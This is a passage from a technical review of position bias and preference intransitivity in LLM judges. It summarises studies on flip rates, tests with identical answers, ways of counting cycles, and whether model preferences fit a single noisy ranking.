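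If the judge outputs only verdicts and sampling is off, we get even less information. When the two orders produce different winners, researchers usually count the pair as a tie, which shows only that the score gap is smaller than the bonus. With a bonus of 0.8 and the scores above, A would tie with B and B with C, yet A would beat C. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had six judges compare school texts and student essays in both orders. Depending on the judge and the texts, 4 to 29 per cent of triples had this form, while 0.0 per cent were true cycles in every case.

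Developers who want to make only one call per pair often randomise the order. Over many pairs, each chatbot then gets the bonus about as often as its opponents do, so no chatbot gains on average. But each judgment is still biased. In the example with a difference of 1, the judge chooses A with a probability of 0.92 or 0.38, depending on the order. This matters most for training data in which each pair appears only once, because nobody can tell which labels would change if the order were reversed.

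Telling the judge to ignore the order does not reliably prevent position bias. Lukassen and colleagues included this instruction in their prompt, and several of the models they tested still had a clear bias.

### If the bonus differs between pairs

The two formulas still work if the bonus differs between pairs, as long as it is the same in both orders of each pair. But a researcher could not then estimate the bonus on some pairs and subtract it from others that the judge saw in only one order.

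Averaging probabilities across the two orders is also riskier when position bias varies between pairs. Suppose A, B and C score 2, 1 and 0, and the judge has no position bias when it compares A with B or B with C, but gives the first option a bonus of 3 when it compares A with C. The averaged probabilities are 0.73 for A over B, 0.73 for B over C and 0.63 for A over C. They violate strong stochastic transitivity, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that no scale with equal noise fits the judge. Half the difference between the first option's log-odds in the two orders would recover the gap of 2 between A and C. Averaging can't produce a cycle here, because it keeps the direction of every preference.

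There is good evidence that the bonus varies. Brocai and Becker looked at the pairs where a judge's verdict depended on the order. GPT-5.4-mini chose the first text in 97 per cent of these pairs when it judged how easy school texts were to understand, but in only 3 per cent when it judged student essays. Its bonus must have changed sign between the two tasks.

The bonus can also change sign within one task. Lukassen and colleagues tested Perplexity Decider, a model that outputs a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. Swapping the answers changed about 8 per cent of its verdicts, but the share of verdicts for the second slot stayed the same. With a constant bonus, all the changes would have favoured the same slot.

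If the bonus were constant, the log-odds in one order would determine the log-odds in the other, since s(B,A) = 2b − s(A,B). One order would then be enough to predict which verdicts flip, meaning that the judge chooses the other answer after a swap. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) tried to predict flips for four small open-weight judges. Their baseline used the gap between the judge's scores for outputting A and B, its stated confidence, its choice and the lengths of the answers. Given one pair of answers whose verdict flipped and one whose verdict didn't, the baseline rated the first as more likely to flip 51 to 78 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A linear probe on the judge's activations just before the verdict did so 62 to 85 per cent of the time.

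The weak baseline is evidence against a constant bonus, but it isn't decisive. The judges wrote brief reasoning before each verdict, so the final log-odds may mostly reflect a conclusion they had already reached in that reasoning.

### Judges given identical answers

If both answers are identical, their scores are equal and only the bonus remains. Giving a judge the same answer twice therefore seems an easy way to measure position bias. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, using judges that could also declare a tie. They call a preference between identical answers "dark current", after the small current that a light sensor produces in darkness.

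Three judges each compared identical ordinary texts 40 times and declared a tie every time. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, chose a winner in all 80 comparisons where both answers were empty or contained only spaces. Its false preference rate over all 120 comparisons would be 67 per cent, although its rate on ordinary text was zero.

The researchers also wrote 60 pairs of answers that differed in wording but met the same requirements on a checklist. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. The researchers counted choosing the same answer twice as a stable content preference and choosing the same slot twice as a slot preference.

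| Judge | Same answer twice | Same slot twice | A winner in one order, a tie in the other | Tie twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 58 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27 | 32 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 | 5 | 21 | 34 |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B both chose a winner in nearly every comparison, but the order of presentation determined almost all of Llama's choices and only about half of Qwen's. The 27 stable preferences are not necessarily mistakes, because a judge may reasonably prefer one wording to another.

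Llama's results also show why a test with identical answers can miss position bias. A judge may detect that the two texts are the same and return a tie without evaluating either, so its position bonus has no effect. When the wording differed, Llama chose by position in 58 of 60 pairs. It still responded to content, choosing the better answer in 61 per cent of comparisons when that answer met one more requirement than the other, and in all of them when it met five more. We would expect this pattern if a large position bonus were added to a real difference in score.

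A judge could also pass the identical-answer test by always declaring a tie, but it would then be useless. Usami and colleagues therefore paired that test with a usefulness test on 102 items from RewardBench 2. In one comparison the judge saw the benchmark's preferred answer twice, and in others it saw the preferred answer and a rejected one of similar length. To count as useful, a judge needed a lower confidence bound of at least 75 per cent on its rate of choosing the preferred answer over the rejected one.

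Neither Qwen2.5-32B nor Qwen3.6-35B ever preferred one of two identical answers. When told simply to choose the better answer, both were also accurate enough to be useful, with success rates of 82 and 87 per cent. When told to choose a winner only if it had a material advantage, they fell to 59 and 79 per cent, and both missed the threshold for usefulness, Qwen3.6-35B by half a percentage point. Most of Qwen2.5-32B's drop came from ties, which rose from 1 to 67 out of 204 comparisons. Under the stricter instruction, its success rate also depended on the order of the answers, at 46 per cent in one order and 72 per cent in the other. The identical-answer test did not reveal this gap, although the researchers can't rule out that changes in the judge's behaviour during the test contributed to it.

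In a separate test, Usami and colleagues asked three newer judges to compare computer programs, ignoring style, length and efficiency. They used programs because they could run two of them on every input in a fixed set and check whether the outputs matched. All three judges declared a tie for all 96 pairs of programs that were written differently but behaved identically, whichever program came first. One of them, gpt-oss-120b, also chose the correct program over a faulty one every time. The programs were short and simple, so the result may not carry over to essays or advice, where it is much harder to establish that two answers are equally good.

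### How strong is position bias in current judges?

The best LLM judges of 2026 have much less position bias than those of 2024. Lukassen and colleagues gave seven LLM judges 439 pairs of answers in both orders. They also repeated each comparison in the same order to measure how often verdicts changed by chance, and subtracted that share. After this correction, swapping the answers changed 37 per cent of GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts and 21 per cent of GPT-4o's. The figures for the five judges from 2026 were 1 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 3 per cent for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and 6 per cent for Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.8-27B.

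They also tested eight typed decision models, including Perplexity Decider and Clef. Swapping the order changed 8 to 24 per cent of these models' verdicts beyond what chance would explain. Perplexity Decider and Clef are both built on Qwen3.8-27B, and their figures were 8 and 14 per cent respectively, compared with 6 per cent for Qwen itself. The additional training could have caused the difference, but some of it may be because the LLM judges wrote an explanation before their verdict and the typed decision models did not.

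Small judges have far more position bias. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that swapping the order of the answers produced inconsistent verdicts on 76 per cent of 1,120 pairs for Llama3-8B, 44 per cent for Qwen3-4B and 25 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Shaik and colleagues tested judges with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on JudgeBench, a benchmark in which one answer is objectively correct, and found flip rates of 32 to 50 per cent. When they repeated 100 comparisons in the same order, no verdict changed, so chance cannot explain the flips.

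Other studies measure how much a judge favours one position overall. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges with built-in reasoning switched off and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from one half. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers, the distance was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.083 for GPT-5.4 and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Qwen 3 8B was also almost perfectly consistent across repeated runs, with a reliability of 0.992, but high reliability doesn't rule out position bias, because a judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly consistent too.

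Opposite biases on different pairs cancel out in the overall lean but not in the flip rate, so order can have a large effect even when the lean is small. GPT-5.4-mini had a lean of only 0.013 in this study, but Brocai and Becker found that it strongly favoured the first slot on one set of texts and the second slot on another.

### Close pairs and distant pairs

If position bias works like a bonus, it should change the verdict mainly when two answers are close in quality. Brocai and Becker tested this by comparing the quarter of text pairs whose human ratings were closest with the quarter whose ratings were furthest apart. On the school texts, GPT-5.4-mini chose the same text in both orders for 66 per cent of close pairs and 96 per cent of distant ones. For Gemma-3-4B, the figures were 9 and 46 per cent. All six judges were more consistent on distant pairs, for both school texts and essays.

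Harder benchmarks don't always produce more flips. Norman and colleagues found a median flip rate of 9 per cent on MT-Bench and 17 per cent on JudgeBench, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less often on JudgeBench. This is probably because flips depend on how large a gap the judge perceives between the two answers. A strong judge may spot an error in the wrong answer that a weaker judge misses, and so see a large gap between answers that look similar to the weaker judge.

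Brocai and Becker argue that verdicts that flip with the order do little harm to a ranking when the pair is close. Under the Bradley–Terry model, reversing a verdict changes the log-likelihood of the data by the size of the score gap, which is small for close pairs. For example, Gemma-3-4B chose the same school text in both orders for only 22 per cent of pairs, and whenever its verdict depended on the order, it chose the first text. Yet the ranking computed from its verdicts in both orders correlated at 0.68 with the teachers' ranking, about the same as the 0.69 of GPT-5.4-nano, which was consistent on 78 per cent of pairs. Gemma's verdicts therefore contained a good deal of information about quality despite an extreme position bias.

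The argument holds only if every pair is shown in both orders, or the orders are at least balanced. If one chatbot's answers always came first, the bonus would raise its score in every comparison instead of averaging out. Close pairs also matter more when the goal is to rank chatbots of nearly equal quality.

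## Do AI judges' preferences form cycles?

Capable LLM judges rarely produce cycles, but published rates range from below 1 per cent to above 60 per cent, mainly because researchers count different things.

### What to count

The simplest measure is the share of triples that are cyclic. A judge that chose by coin flip would average a quarter, because three comparisons have eight equally likely outcomes and two of them are cycles.

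Some studies instead report the share of larger sets that contain any cycle, which gives higher figures for the same judge. Four answers need six comparisons, which have 64 possible outcomes. Only 24 of these are consistent with a ranking, because four answers can be ordered in 24 ways. Choosing by coin flip would therefore produce a cycle in 62.5 per cent of sets of four and 88 per cent of sets of five.

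Ties make an even bigger difference. If A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C, some studies count the triple as a violation of transitivity even though it contains no cycle.

### Two older judges in detail

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions. For each of four triples of language models, the judges compared the models' answers to every instruction, two at a time. Each judge saw each pair of answers in both orders, twice per order, with random sampling turned off. The researchers averaged the judge's verdict probabilities over these four runs. They treated an average between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie, then repeated the analysis without this rule.

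| Models compared | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, without | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A far ahead of B, B far ahead of C | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| A far ahead of B, B close to C | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
| A close to B, B far ahead of C | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
| All three close | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

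With ties included, GPT-4-Turbo violates transitivity on 4 to 8 per cent of instructions and GPT-3.5-Turbo on 21 to 23 per cent. Without ties, the only violations left are true cycles, which neither judge produces on more than 3 per cent of instructions.

Many of the violations with ties may be harmless, because a judge that follows a scale perfectly can produce them. If A, B and C have Bradley–Terry scores of 0.16, 0.08 and 0, the judge chooses A over B and B over C with probability 0.52, which counts as a tie, but A over C with probability 0.54, which counts as a win.

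GPT-3.5-Turbo has so many violations when ties are counted because of its strong position bias. On more than 96 per cent of instructions, swapping the order of the answers changed its preference on at least one of the three pairs, and averaging two opposite preferences gives a result near one half. When ties are excluded, it produces about as few cycles as GPT-4-Turbo. Xu and colleagues suggest that other fixed biases, such as a preference for longer answers, determine its remaining preferences. A judge that always chose the longer answer would never produce a cycle, so a low cycle rate is not evidence of good judgment.

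GPT-4-Turbo's preferences formed cycles on 23 of the 805 instructions when the three models it judged were close in ability, but on only 2 when they were far apart. GPT-3.5-Turbo did not show this pattern.

Showing each pair in both orders, rather than once in a random order, reduced GPT-4-Turbo's violations by 17 to 44 per cent. The reduction was smallest when all three models being judged were close. Showing both orders slightly increased the violations of GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose opposite verdicts in the two orders became ties.

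Position bias could also explain most of the violations that remained. For the three close models, GPT-4-Turbo preferred the same answer in both orders for every pair on 217 instructions, and violated transitivity on only one of them. It violated transitivity on 67 of the other 588. Xu and colleagues conclude that position bias isn't the only cause, but for these three models that conclusion rests on a single instruction. The comparison may also exaggerate the effect of order, because a judge is more likely to prefer the same answer in both orders when that answer is clearly better.

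### Near misses and large contradictions

A count of cycles treats all contradictions alike. If a judge always chooses A over B and B over C, the count is the same whether it chooses A over C 49 per cent of the time or never. Xu and colleagues therefore also use a graded measure called soft non-transitivity deviation. Log-odds add up under the Bradley–Terry model, so the researchers can predict each of the three probabilities from the other two. They compare each prediction with the observed probability using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and average the three results. A judge that fits the Bradley–Terry model exactly scores zero.

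GPT-4-Turbo scored between 0.11 and 0.14 on the four triples, and GPT-3.5-Turbo between 0.26 and 0.27. GPT-3.5-Turbo therefore fits a scale much worse than you would expect from its low rate of true cycles. But the score measures deviation from the Bradley–Terry formula, not from transitivity, so a judge with a consistent order can still score above zero.

### Ties and lost information

Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, argue that ties cause most violations of transitivity. They had judges compare answers to 580 questions in both orders. Their baseline method recorded a tie whenever the two orders gave different results. They then counted the sets of four or five answers that contained any violation, including those involving ties.

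| Judge | Sets of four, baseline | Sets of four, TrustJudge | Sets of five, baseline | Sets of five, TrustJudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.4% | 8.1% | 54.7% | 17.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.3% | 3.8% | 37.0% | 8.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 7.2% | 1.9% | 15.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-4o | 11.7% | 2.8% | 24.3% | 6.0% |

Recording a tie discards which answer the judge favoured and how strongly. If a judge gives A a 95 per cent chance of winning when A comes first and a 45 per cent chance when B comes first, the baseline method records a tie, although the judge favours A overall. TrustJudge adds up the probability of each outcome (win, loss or tie) across the two orders and picks the outcome with the highest total. This cut violations in sets of four answers by 73 to 81 per cent.

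That is good evidence that ties cause most of the violations, but weaker evidence that TrustJudge recovers the judge's real preferences. Suppose A ties with B, B ties with C, and A beats C. Breaking both ties with coin flips would produce a cycle only a quarter of the time, so chance alone would remove three-quarters of these violations. The coin flips would also create some new cycles, for instance among triples in which all three pairs were tied.

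TrustJudge also agreed more often with the human-checked verdicts. For Llama-3.1-8B, agreement rose from 76 to 82 per cent. This measure has a similar weakness, because it counts a tie as wrong whenever the reference verdict names a winner, whereas picking a winner by coin flip would be right half the time.

Wang, Song and colleagues make a related argument that a judge rating answers from 1 to 5 may give two answers a 4 and still prefer one of them in a direct comparison. When they asked for ratings out of 100 and averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the judge's probability for each, the share of pairs on which Llama-3.1-70B's ratings conflicted with its comparisons fell from 23 to 15 per cent.

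### Newer judges

GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo are several generations old, but *Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested newer judges on the four-answer prompts of RewardBench 2. GPT-5.2 produced a cycle on 5.0 per cent of prompts and DeepSeek-V3.2 on 8.2 per cent. Choosing each preference by coin flip would produce a cycle on 62.5 per cent. Four answers form four triples, of which at most two can be cyclic, so at most 2.5 per cent of GPT-5.2's triples and 4.1 per cent of DeepSeek-V3.2's were cyclic. These upper limits are close to the rates for GPT-4-Turbo, although the tests differ too much for a direct comparison.

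A judge can also avoid cycles by declaring ties. When Liu and colleagues tried several prompts on Qwen3-32B, the prompts that led to more ties produced fewer cycles. One prompt gave a cycle rate of 2.3 per cent and an accuracy of 77 per cent, and another gave 6.7 and 86 per cent. Ties lower the rate in this study because a tie can't be part of a cycle, but they raise it in the TrustJudge count.

On long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found cycle rates of 4.7 per cent for GPT-4o, 12.2 per cent for Llama-4 and 15.3 per cent for Gemini 2.5. The researchers left out triples in which one answer had already won both its comparisons, because these can't be cyclic. This raises both the reported rates and the rate expected from coin flips, which would be a quarter if all triples were counted.

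*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* had judges compare each pair of six answers in both orders, giving 30 verdicts for each of 650 questions. It calculates the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for all 30 to fit one ranking, with ties allowed. Any pair whose result depends on the order needs at least one change, so we can subtract one for each such pair to estimate how much inconsistency is left after accounting for order.

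| Judge and answers | Changes needed | Pairs that depend on order | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, six models of varied ability | 1.09 | 1.08 | 0.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, six answers from one model | 4.08 | 3.75 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5-Chat, six models of varied ability | 2.16 | 2.15 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5-Chat, six answers from one model | 6.70 | 6.54 | 0.16 |
| People, six models of varied ability | 2.24 | 2.18 | 0.06 |
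| People, six answers from one model | 6.52 | 4.98 | 1.54 |

Almost all of the inconsistency came from pairs whose result depended on the order in which the two answers were shown. The remaining inconsistency may understate the number of cycles, because we can settle each order-dependent pair in whichever direction fits the other pairs. People had the most remaining inconsistency on similar answers, but part of it is disagreement between people, because different people judged the two orders.

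Both judges in the table are from 2025. The best judges of 2026 have much less position bias, so they should also produce fewer cycles, but none of these studies tested them.

There is some evidence from newer models, but it is about their choices between tasks, not their judgments of answers. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models, up to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, choose which of two questions to answer and then answer it. More capable models tended to produce fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the logarithm of the cycle rate. The correlation was −0.60 without the six models that had strong position bias. In a similar experiment with work tasks, excluding models with strong position bias weakened the correlation to −0.25, which was not statistically significant.

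### Judges that reason before answering

Reasoning before the verdict does not reliably reduce cycles. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo write out its reasoning when it compared the three close models. The order of the answers then affected fewer of its preferences, and the number of instructions on which all three pairs were consistent rose from 217 to 301. But transitivity violations with ties rose from 68 to 153, and those without ties from 23 to 47. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) also found more violations with written reasoning, even though the reasoning made the judges more accurate.

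A likely cause is that a judge becomes almost certain of its verdict once it has written an argument for it. If it argues for A when the answers are shown in one order and for B when they are shown in the other, its average probability for A is close to one half, and tiny differences decide which answer counts as the winner. Without written reasoning, the judge's probabilities are less extreme, so their average can still show which answer it favours.

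Results for models trained to reason are mixed. Wang, Song and colleagues tested a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. It violated transitivity in 45 per cent of sets of four, compared with 20 per cent for the ordinary version. The researchers suspect that training focused on mathematics damaged its ability to judge. By contrast, *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* found that gpt-oss-120b was more consistent at high reasoning effort than at low.

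### Are cycles concentrated in a few documents?

A judge with a low average cycle rate could still be very inconsistent on a few documents. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents, which gives 28 pairs and 56 triples per document. Each judge compared every pair three times, so the two orders couldn't be used equally often, and position bias may have caused some of the cycles.

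On coherence, only 0.8 to 4.1 per cent of triples were cyclic, but a third to a half of the documents had at least one cycle. Gupta and Kumar take this as a sign that the averages hide widespread inconsistency. But with 56 triples per document, even rare cycles will affect many documents. If each triple had an independent 0.8 per cent chance of being cyclic, the share of documents with at least one cycle would be

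$$1 - 0.992^{56} = 0.36.$$

| Judge | Cyclic triples | Documents with a cycle | Expected if triples were independent | Cyclic triples in the worst document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.8% | 33% | 36% | 2 of 56 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.4% | 47% | 55% | 4 of 56 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.2% | 50% | 71% | 8 of 56 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1 | 4.1% | 50% | 90% | 17 of 56 |

Llama's cycles appear in about as many documents as they would if they were scattered across the whole set. If Mistral's cycles were scattered that way, nine in ten documents would have one, but only half do, so its cycles are concentrated in fewer documents.

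Some concentration is unavoidable, because one wrong verdict can create several cycles. If a judge prefers the worst of eight summaries to the best, but otherwise ranks them consistently, each of the six in between forms a cycle with those two. If Mistral followed a fixed ranking but reversed each comparison with the same small probability, a rate of 4.1 per cent would put a cycle in about 60 per cent of documents, not far above the observed half. The worst document is better evidence of concentration. It has 17 cyclic triples, about a quarter of Mistral's total, whereas coin flips would produce 14 on average.

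The frequency of cycles also depended on the criterion. Llama produced a cycle on 33 per cent of documents when it judged coherence and on 67 per cent when it judged fluency. Almost all the summaries were fluent, so they differed little on that criterion.

Gupta and Kumar also tested whether removing cycles would make the judges' rankings agree more with people's. For each judge, they looked for the ranking of the eight summarisation systems that contradicted the fewest of its verdicts, and compared it with a ranking by share of wins. Agreement with the human ranking of coherence improved for Llama, fell for GPT-4o-mini and stayed the same for the other two judges. Each change was a difference of one pair out of the 28 pairs of systems. There were so few cycles that removing them could change little, so this result can't settle whether the cycles are noise or systematic.

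Mistral's preferences were free of cycles in 96 per cent of triples, but its overall ranking agreed with the human one on only 15 of the 28 pairs of systems, barely more than chance.

### Rankings that depend on the baseline

Averaging over many instructions removes almost all cycles between models. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo compare 20 models on AlpacaEval, which makes 1,140 triples of models, and found no cycle in the average win rates. When they used one randomly chosen call per comparison instead of averaging four, a cycle appeared between Qwen1.5-72B, Yi-34B and Claude 3 Opus.

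The win rates still didn't fit a single scale exactly. GPT-4-Turbo's answers beat GPT-4o's 50 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o's beat Claude 3 Opus's 68 per cent of the time. The Bradley–Terry model therefore predicts that GPT-4-Turbo's answers would beat Claude 3 Opus's 68 per cent of the time, but they did so 72 per cent of the time.

Small departures like this matter for benchmarks that compare every model with one baseline. Xu and colleagues used each of 20 models as the baseline in turn. Only 20 per cent of the models kept the same rank in all 20 rankings, and on average 61 per cent held the same position in any two rankings. When they instead compared every pair of models and fitted Bradley–Terry scores, the rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena rose from 0.95 to 0.96. Both methods corrected for answer length.

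They attribute the dependence on the baseline to non-transitive preferences, but it can arise without any cycles. Suppose a judge gives the answers of four models these scores on two instructions and always chooses the higher:

| | Model X | Model Y | Baseline P | Baseline Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Instruction 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

Against baseline P, model X wins once and model Y never wins, so X ranks higher. Against baseline Q, X wins once and Y wins twice, so Y ranks higher. The judge's preferences are transitive on both instructions. The ranking reverses because a win rate counts only how often a model beats the baseline, and the responses it has to beat change with the baseline.

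A baseline that is too strong or too weak also gives little information about the other models. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) compared the ranking from each baseline with the ranking from all pairs, using 22 models, five judges and about 866,000 comparisons on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best baseline was a middling model, Gemma 3 27B, which gave a ranking that agreed with the full one on 98 per cent of model pairs. The worst was the strongest model, o3, at 91 per cent. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model, so those prompts couldn't help to rank the others. A ranking that changes with the baseline is therefore weak evidence of cycles.

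### How much order a low rate implies

A low cycle rate is stronger evidence of large score gaps between answers when the judge samples its verdicts. If a sampling judge follows the Bradley–Terry model with equally spaced scores, a cycle rate of 1 per cent requires gaps of about 2.5 between neighbouring answers, at which the judge would choose the higher-scoring neighbour 92 per cent of the time. With sampling turned off, a judge repeats even its weakest preference every time, so it can avoid cycles with much smaller gaps.

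The low cycle rates therefore support an approximate ordinal scale, most strongly for answers that clearly differ in quality. They are not evidence of an interval scale, because any consistent order avoids cycles.

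## Can one noisy ranking explain the choices, or are there several?

A model with a low cycle rate may be following one ranking with some noise, or it may be switching between several rankings that agree on most pairs. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argue for one ranking, and Chawla and colleagues argue for several. Neither group had models compare answers to a user's question, but in one of Chawla and colleagues' tasks, models picked the funnier of two jokes, which is close to what an LLM judge does.

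### The case for one ranking

Mazeika and colleagues compiled 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed 23 language models pairs of these descriptions and asked which outcome each model would prefer, allowing only A or B as an answer. Each model judged a pair ten times in each order, and the researchers used the share of those 20 answers favoring an outcome as the probability that the model would choose it over the other.

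Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 pairs, far too many to test this way. The researchers began with a random selection of pairs in which every outcome appeared twice and fitted a Thurstonian model to the answers. They then kept adding pairs of outcomes that had close fitted means and few comparisons so far. They estimated a mean and a variance for each outcome from the final 8,965 pairs, about 7 per cent of the total.

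A model with 1,000 adjustable numbers can fit a good deal of noise, so it should be judged on how well it predicts choices for pairs that were not used to fit it. Mazeika and colleagues drew such pairs at random and checked whether the fitted utilities predicted which outcome the language model chose more often. The predictions were correct for 92.0 per cent of pairs with GPT-4o and 50.3 per cent with a simulated chooser that answered at random. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) applied the same method to 28 combinations of model and subject, and every fit predicted more than 85 per cent of held-out choices.

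The fitted utilities predict the choices of more capable models better. Across the models, their accuracy correlated at 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. More capable models also chose more decisively and produced fewer cycles. Mazeika and colleagues put the cycle rate of the largest models below 1 per cent, although their figure for GPT-4o, a base-10 logarithm of −1.61, equals about 2.5 per cent. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini also changed little when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors or replaced the labels A and B.

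Some choices depended on the order of the options. Offered 3,000 dollars or a car, GPT-4o answered A in both orders. It chose the money in both orders when the amount was 10,000 dollars, and the car in both orders when it was 1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret "always A" as the model's way of expressing indifference, and note that averaging over the two orders makes the fitted utilities more accurate. But a constant bonus for option A would produce the same pattern, because it would decide only the close comparisons. Averaging would improve the fit in that case too. If there is such a bonus, GPT-4o might slightly prefer the car to 3,000 dollars, but the bonus could hide that preference and the averaged data would record a tie.

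### A test for a single scale

Chawla and colleagues tested seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters on four tasks, each with 50 items. Two tasks have correct answers and ask which of two US cities has more people and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. The other two ask which of two jokes is funnier and which of two people a self-driving car should sacrifice. The last comes from the Moral Machine, an experiment that asked the public about such dilemmas. The models compared all 1,225 pairs in each task repeatedly, in both orders and with four wordings of the instructions.

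For each model and task, the researchers sorted the items by their average win rate against all the others. They then took every set of three items in that order, with A highest and C lowest, and measured how far it fell short of strong stochastic transitivity:

$$D = \text{average of } \max\big(\max(P(A,B),\,P(B,C)) - P(A,C),\; 0\big).$$

If a model chooses A over B and B over C at a rate of 0.73 each, but A over C at only 0.60, the triple contributes 0.13. If it chooses A over C at a rate of 0.80, the triple contributes nothing.

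Even a model with a perfect scale would have some deficit by chance. To estimate how much, the researchers assumed that the probability of one item beating another depends only on the difference between their average win rates. They fitted the increasing curve that best matched the data, without assuming it was logistic, and simulated 1,000 sets of choices from it, each with as many comparisons as the real data. A real deficit larger than almost all the simulated ones is evidence against a single scale with the same noise on every item.

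The real deficit was significantly larger than the baseline in nearly all cases. The researchers repeated the test within each of the eight combinations of wording and order. They list these results for 27 combinations of model and task, and all are significant. But the size of the effect varied widely. The median excess over the baseline was 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine, or about nine percentage points per triple, but only 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations. An excess that small could be due to error in the baseline, which is an approximation that works best when the items' scores are close together.

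### One order with unequal noise

Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ranking can explain the choices if the noise is independent and identically distributed. The conclusion depends on the noise being identically distributed, because choices based on a single ranking can violate strong stochastic transitivity when some options have noisier values than others. The Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted allows the noise to differ between options.

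Suppose A, B and C have means of 1, 0.5 and 0, and standard deviations of 3, 0.1 and 0.1. A might be a joke with a pun that the model only sometimes recognises. B and C might be plain jokes, with B always slightly funnier than C.

| Comparison | Difference in means | Standard deviation of the difference | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.5 | 3.00 | 0.57 |
| B over C | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.9998 |
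| A over C | 1.0 | 3.00 | 0.63 |

Strong stochastic transitivity would require the model to choose A over C at least 99.98 per cent of the time, so this triple falls short by 0.37. The majority choice in every pair still follows a single order, A, B, C. A Thurstonian model can violate the strong condition in this way only if the variances can differ between items. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses a version with a standard deviation of 1 for every item, which always satisfies the condition.

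Unequal variances cannot produce a majority cycle. In the Thurstonian formula, A beats B more than half the time exactly when A has the higher mean, whatever the variances, and the means cannot form a cycle. This remains true if the noise on different options is correlated. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2024) shows that choice models of this kind imply moderate stochastic transitivity, which means that if the chooser usually prefers A to B and B to C, the probability of choosing A over C is at least the smaller of the other two probabilities. In the example, 0.63 is above 0.57, so the condition holds.

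Majority cycles are therefore much stronger evidence against a single order. In one example from Chawla and colleagues, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. However, fifty items form 19,600 triples, so a single striking cycle could be due to chance, and the researchers do not report how common such cycles were for each model. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) offers a formal test that would suit their data. Its null hypothesis is that weak stochastic transitivity fails, so a significant result is evidence for a single order.

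Position bias could also cause the violations. Testing each order separately does not remove it, because even a constant bonus for one position can produce a cycle when each pair is shown in only one order. When the data are pooled over both orders, a constant bonus still lets the average choice probability rise with the score difference, so strong stochastic transitivity holds. A constant bonus alone therefore cannot explain the violations in the pooled data, but a bonus that varies from pair to pair could, and Brocai and Becker's results suggest that such variation is common.

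### How consistent rankings produce a cycle

Chawla and colleagues propose that a language model resembles a crowd. It learns from text by millions of authors and from the feedback of many annotators, so it may have absorbed several rankings, each consistent in itself. The Marquis de Condorcet pointed out in the eighteenth century that a majority vote among such rankings can produce a cycle. Suppose a model has three rankings and picks one at random for each comparison:

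| Ranking | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Majority choice | A, two-thirds | B, two-thirds | C, two-thirds |

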